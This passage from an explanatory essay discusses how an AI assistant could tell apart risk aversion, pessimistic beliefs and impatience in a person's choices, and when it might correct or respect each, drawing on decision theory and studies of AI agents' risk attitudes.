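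exp(−k × total regret)

Regret is how much worse the person's choice is than the best available one if a given candidate is correct, and k controls how quickly the observer becomes confident. The observer then picks a situation where the best choice under each of the two leading candidates has high regret under the other.

A single choice among these options would tell our three people apart, but changing the venture's prize would not. The table shows what each option is worth to each person today.

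| Option | Cautious | Pessimistic | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 today | $50 | $50 | **$50** |
| $60 in a year | **$60** | $60 | $37.50 |
| Coin flip for $140, paid in a year | $16.30 | **$70** | $43.75 |

Cheng and colleagues prove that some situation separates any two candidates on the list, provided there are at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two outcomes, everyone would choose the option with the lower chance of the worse one. With three or more, even an observer who picks situations at random will eventually identify the right candidate. In simulations with 36 candidates, this took up to 5,000 rounds with random situations and was much faster with well-chosen ones. Learning was slower when the observer also had to find the discount factor.

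The result can be wrong if the list of candidates is incomplete. The question in the table doesn't involve the venture, so it identifies the pessimist by elimination, as someone patient and risk-neutral who values the venture at only $50. The ambiguity-averse person would choose the same coin flip and look like a pessimist. The mixed person with a = 0.6 would take the $60 and look cautious. Cheng and colleagues' candidates don't differ in beliefs, because the method assumes that people accept the odds the observer states.

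Cheng and colleagues also assume that people always choose what is best for them. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) allows for mistakes by updating more cautiously. In its experiments, each answer multiplies the weight on a candidate risk attitude by about 0.55 if the candidate predicted the answer and 0.45 if not. If a person answers in line with their preferences only 60% of the time, then after 100 questions that distinguish the true candidate from a rival, the true one will typically have predicted 20 more answers correctly, which makes it about 55 times as likely. If the person answers in line with their preferences 90% of the time, about 25 such questions are enough. In simulations, the method roughly identified the right risk attitude within 100 questions, though few real clients would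 answer that many.

When the simulated person's true attitude was not on the list, the method became almost certain of a similar attitude that was on it. High confidence therefore shows only that one candidate fits better than the others on the list. If a client doubted the odds that an adviser quoted for a portfolio, an observer whose list contained only risk attitudes would mistake that doubt for an attitude to risk.

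*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that choosing questions adaptively does no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes worse, when people's preferences or answers are very unstable. Questions also take up people's time. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), which studies AI agents that act for users on the web, an agent that ignored this burden asked its users 1.79 times as many questions and did worse overall once the researchers counted the burden.

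### Do the answers carry over to other decisions?

The coin flip is useful only if people are as cautious about ventures as they are about coins. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) compared households' choices of deductibles for car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that each household was equally risk-averse in both, and many households seemed more cautious about their homes than their cars. But the test assumes that households know their chances of making a claim. A household that overestimated its chance of a home claim would also look more cautious about its home, so the result could reflect mistaken beliefs rather than unstable attitudes.

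Other studies compare people with their peers. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) examined how employees of the aluminum company Alcoa chose retirement investments and five kinds of insurance. People who took more risk than their colleagues in one area tended to do so in others, especially among the insurance choices. This is encouraging, but an assistant can't infer from a stable ranking what sum a particular person would accept in place of a gamble.

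The size of the stakes matters too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices across three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households was stable between choices with similar stakes but not between choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth or access to credit did not seem to explain the change in ranking.

Extrapolating from small gambles can also give absurd results. Suppose someone with exponential utility turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110. The formula implies that they would also refuse any coin flip that might cost them $800, even if they could win a billion dollars. Few people are that cautious, so an observer who wants to predict large decisions should ask about large sums, even if the questions must be hypothetical.

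*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues for fitting an AI agent to its user with general questions about risk rather than hypothetical choices between lotteries, because the lottery results depend too much on the sums, the odds and the context. It cites a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which people's answers about how willing they were to take risks predicted what they did in experiments with real money. But answers that predict behavior don't necessarily separate risk attitudes from beliefs, since someone may say they are willing to take risks because they like risk or because they expect things to turn out well.

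People may also shade their answers to make a good impression, though it is unclear whether they would do this as much with an AI system as with another person. Adaptive questions also give them a financial reason to shade their answers, because refusing one offer raises the next. Suppose an observer makes the cautious person three offers in place of the $100 coin flip and will carry out one of the three choices at random. The first offer is $50, and each later offer is lower if the person accepted the previous one and higher if they refused, with the range halved each time.

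| Strategy | Offers | Value of the session to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | Accept $50, $25 and $12.50 | $26 |
| Refuse the first offer | Refuse $50, accept $75 and $62.50 | $42 |

The cautious person gains $16 by lying once, and the observer wrongly concludes that they value the flip at between $50 and $62.50. The simulated people in the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues never lie this way, because they consider each question on its own. An observer can remove the incentive to lie by drawing the choice that will count from a fixed list before the session begins, so that no answer can improve a later offer.

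### What existing records can replace

Records of past decisions avoid some of these problems, because the stakes were real and nobody was choosing in order to influence the next question. A trading app's records, for example, can show what an investor bought and what else was available at the time.

Some records contain enough variation to replace part of an experiment. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, by Ericson, Kircher and colleagues, shows that an observer can use choices from different menus of insurance plans to separate how cautious people are from how likely they think a loss is. The method needs no data on claims and doesn't assume that people's beliefs are correct. But the full separation holds in a textbook model of insurance, and an observer who sees only choices with two outcomes still can't distinguish overweighting a risk from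 overestimating it.

In principle, an observer could answer all the protocol's questions from records. Deposits in an insured savings account could reveal someone's patience, and casino bets their attitude to known odds. The observer could then infer their beliefs from what those two estimates don't explain about their investments in ventures. But any error in the first two estimates would carry over into the third. Suppose the cautious person is less cautious in casinos, with a = 0.6 there instead of 0.322. The observer would calculate their belief about the venture as 1/2^0.6, or 66%, and mistake someone who knows the odds for a pessimist. The wheel question would still give 80%, because its answer doesn't depend on a.

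Records seldom contain anything like the wheel question, because markets rarely let people choose between a bet on their own venture and a bet with known odds for the same prize. In their review of field studies, Barseghyan and colleagues discuss combining records with survey questions about the risks people think they face. Similarly, an assistant with access to someone's accounts could ask them how likely they think a venture is to succeed before inferring anything from whether they invest.

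## Which of the three should an assistant respect, and which correct?

The usual view is that an assistant should correct mistaken beliefs with evidence but respect tastes, which are a person's own. If it knows why someone values the $100 venture at only $50, it should tell the pessimist that such ventures succeed 80% of the time, but accept the cautious person's dislike of risk and the impatient person's dislike of waiting. However, some kinds of caution may be errors, and some apparent impatience is really a belief.

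### From choices to welfare

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices show what is good for a person only when combined with a theory of that person's mistakes. In their example, someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they ask for the reverse. Either arrangement gives each berry an even chance, so an observer who assumes the person knows the odds can't tell which berry they prefer.

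But suppose the person also bets money on tails after six heads, even when a correct bet on tails has only a 45% chance of paying $1, compared with 55% for a correct bet on heads. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due." Once the observer has identified this mistake, they can infer that the person, who asks for blueberries if tails comes up, prefers blueberries, because the person thinks tails is more likely.

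This method assumes that money is worth the same to the person after heads and after tails, which we can't prove from the choices alone. Köszegi and Rabin reply that the standard approach relies on untestable assumptions too. For example, someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might be happiest if another person imposed the death without offering a choice. We can't rule this out from their choices, only by assuming something about what people are like.

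Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid theories about hidden preferences. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is timed or presented. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked. They exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step into traffic.

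Both approaches support correcting the pessimist, who has misunderstood what the venture offers. Köszegi and Rabin would combine the pessimist's original choice with the mistaken belief to work out what the pessimist values. Bernheim and Rangel would usually discard that choice and look for ones the pessimist made with a correct understanding, because they doubt that researchers can often reconstruct what someone thought the options were.

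### Is caution ever a mistake?

If someone is cautious because extra money means less and less to them, there is nothing to correct. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a second kind of caution in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, arguing that two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably give different weight to the worse outcomes. Her theory uses the formula for rank-dependent utility, which weights the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, but she offers it as an account of rational choice as well as behavior. Her weighting function, r, represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the theory is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

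The cautious person has a twin of this kind, who values every dollar equally but has r(p) = p^3.1. Both value the venture at $50 and the coin flip at $11.60, and they agree about every other gamble that pays either one prize or nothing. But if the venture paid $50 when it failed, the cautious person would value it at $88 and the twin at $75. If expected utility theory is the correct account of rationality, the assistant has a reason to respect the original person's caution but question the twin's.

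The best-known case for the twin's kind of caution is another example from Allais. *Risk and Rationality* (Briggs 2015), a review of Buchak's book of the same name, uses it to explain the theory.

| | 89% of cases | 10% of cases | 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Option 3 | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
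| Option 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, but option 4 to option 3. This violates expected utility theory, because the two pairs differ only in the first column, where both options in a pair pay the same. Buchak thinks the first column can matter because it determines whether the person is giving up a guarantee. If $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million and r(p) = p², options 1 and 2 are worth 1 and 0.99, while options 3 and 4 are worth 0.012 and 0.02.

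If a person with this attitude learned that the 89% event had not happened, they would switch to option 2, which would then have a 10-in-11 chance of paying $5 million. Someone who foresaw this would pay a little not to find out before choosing, so an assistant that fully respected their attitude would sometimes have to withhold free information. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) objects that Buchak's theory violates betweenness, the principle that a person who finds two options equally good shouldn't mind letting chance decide between them. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, a sure $25 is as good as a coin flip for $100, but tossing another coin to decide between the two is worth only $18.75.

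Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. He treats the same prize as a different outcome when it comes from a different gamble. Buchak replies that the resulting utilities mix two attitudes together. In one example, the worst outcome of a gamble gets a utility of 5.1 and the best only 2.4. This dispute makes little difference to an assistant, since both sides would let it honor the same choices.

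A more practically important objection comes from *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019), which argues that, on common assumptions, rational people judge whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory. Suppose a coin flip wins $1,000 or loses $750. To someone with r(p) = p² and linear utility, one flip is worth −$313, but a series of 100 flips is worth about $7,560. An assistant would turn down all 100 if it applied this person's risk attitude to each flip separately, but accept them all if it applied that attitude to the whole series. The argument is weaker for rare, large decisions, such as whether to insure a house.

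Probability weighting could be an attitude of the kind Buchak defends or an error, and the choices may look the same either way. An assistant could explain the consequences and see whether the person changes their mind. Someone who pays $13 for a 5% chance of $100 would spend $1,300 on 100 such tickets and win back about $500. If they stop buying once they understand this, the earlier purchases were probably mistakes. If they keep buying, the assistant has much less reason to overrule them. The explanation has to be simple, because some apparent weighting seems to arise from people finding gambles hard to value.

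The argument for respecting ambiguity aversion is that evidence sometimes fails to support any single probability, so the assistant has no correct figure to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. The argument against is that people can often remove the ambiguity themselves. Someone who judges bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn by the worst case could toss a fair coin to choose which color to bet on, which would give them a 50% chance of winning however many balls of each color the urn holds. An assistant could suggest the coin without deciding whether the aversion is rational.

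### Three kinds of impatience

An impatient person who discounts every year at the same rate never reverses a plan. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore gives an assistant no grounds to overrule that person. The person might wish at 70 that they had saved more at 30, but nobody can choose their past spending, so choices can't show how much weight that wish deserves. The assistant can describe what a plan would leave for later years and then follow the person's decision.

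Present bias does produce conflicting choices. Suppose someone multiplies the value of everything in the future by 0.7 and doesn't otherwise discount. Today they would rather have $120 in two days than $100 tomorrow, but tomorrow they will take the $100, because the $120 will be worth only $84 to them. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks a later payment above the $100 only if the later payment is more than about $143, because only then would the person choose it on both days. It ranks the $100 higher only if the later payment is below $100, and it doesn't rank the two if the later payment is between those amounts.

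The method gives a clearer answer about how to spread savings over a lifetime if we count only choices that settle a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one the person would commit to at the start, which is a reason to offer them a way to commit.

However, people may break a plan for other reasons. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without anesthetics and would commit to this beforehand, but asks for them during labor. Her earlier choice was the better guide if she lacked self-control in the moment, but the later one was better if she had underestimated the pain. An assistant that knew only that she had mispredicted her own choice would not know which decision to carry out.

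A fear that promises will fail is a belief, so the assistant should check it against the payer's record. If a payer breaks 10% of its promises each year, a patient person with linear utility is right to value its promise of $100 next year at $90. An assistant that mistook this discount for a preference for earlier money would also take $91 today over a fully insured $100 next year. One that mistook it for present bias might lock the person's money into the unreliable promise. If the fear is realistic, the person needs a guarantee or a more reliable payer.

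### Proposals for AI agents

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, describes two kinds of AI agent. A proxy acts as its user would and copies their attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, developers set the risk attitudes and users choose from a menu of tools, as they do with investment funds. In the paper's example, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014 with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) also proposes letting users choose among agents with different levels of risk and reward.

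The paper accepts that developers may set limits even on proxies, since a self-driving car shouldn't copy a reckless driver. Within those limits, how closely an agent should match its user's attitude to risk depends partly on why the user cares about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing they value if caution was only their strategy for getting money, but they have lost something if they also cared about not running such risks.

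When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, Buchak proposes that it assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them with broken seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the seatbelts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also reasonably complain when someone deprives them of a good chance of gain. Treating losses as more important than missed gains is already a cautious view.

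If developers don't choose a model's risk attitude, users get whatever it has. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a follow-up from the same institute, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and various sure amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, but GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its valuation shifted by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers presented the choices. The valuations of three other recent models shifted by less than 0.2 tokens.

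Telling a model to be cautious can also worsen its choices where risk attitudes shouldn't matter. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In these auctions, bidders should offer exactly what the item is worth to them, however they feel about risk. It reports that models instructed to be risk-averse bid further below that value than models without the instruction.

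In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of matching an AI agent to its user. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an agent. An agent that saw the choices predicted 74% of each person's later choices, and one that saw the instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were about as useful as the instructions. Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who often violated expected utility theory in the ways Allais described. When asked to pick one of the two agents, people did not choose the better one significantly more often than chance.

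These scores measure agreement with what people chose, so an agent would score well by repeating people's mistakes. A proxy that copied the pessimist's choices about ventures would preserve their false belief along with their tastes.

### When the explanations can't be separated

Suppose an assistant knows only that someone values the venture at $50. Telling them the success rate is easy and helps if they are the pessimist, the only one of the three who would change their mind. But the rate has to be right for this venture, and someone who has seen its accounts may have good reason to expect worse than the average.

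The assistant can also act without asking when all the remaining explanations lead to the same choice. If the choice is between a sum today and a coin flip for $100 today, all three people would take the sum if it were above $50 and flip the coin if it were below $11.60. Between those amounts, they disagree. All three would wait a year for a sure $100 if the alternative were less than $62.50 today.

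This rule can fail if the list of explanations omits the true one. For example, someone more cautious than the cautious person might want to take $10 and avoid the coin flip. Adding explanations makes the rule safer but lets it settle fewer decisions. If the assistant allowed every combination of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, it could never act.

Leaving the choice to the person works even when the assistant hasn't considered the true explanation for their behavior. But it leaves a pessimist's mistaken beliefs uncorrected and lets a present-biased person decide at the moment of temptation. The assistant should therefore give the relevant facts first. It should then act if the explanations it is considering all favor the same action and the person has given it permission. Otherwise, it should let the person decide, in advance if temptation is likely.

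Many people prefer to keep the final decision even if the outcome is worse. In the negotiation experiments in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 107 participants said that if they played again they would choose an AI that advised them, and 47 said they would choose one that acted for them, although the AI that acted for them produced the highest welfare. Some who preferred an adviser wanted control, which is a taste, but one said they could make better decisions on their own, and evidence could correct that belief.
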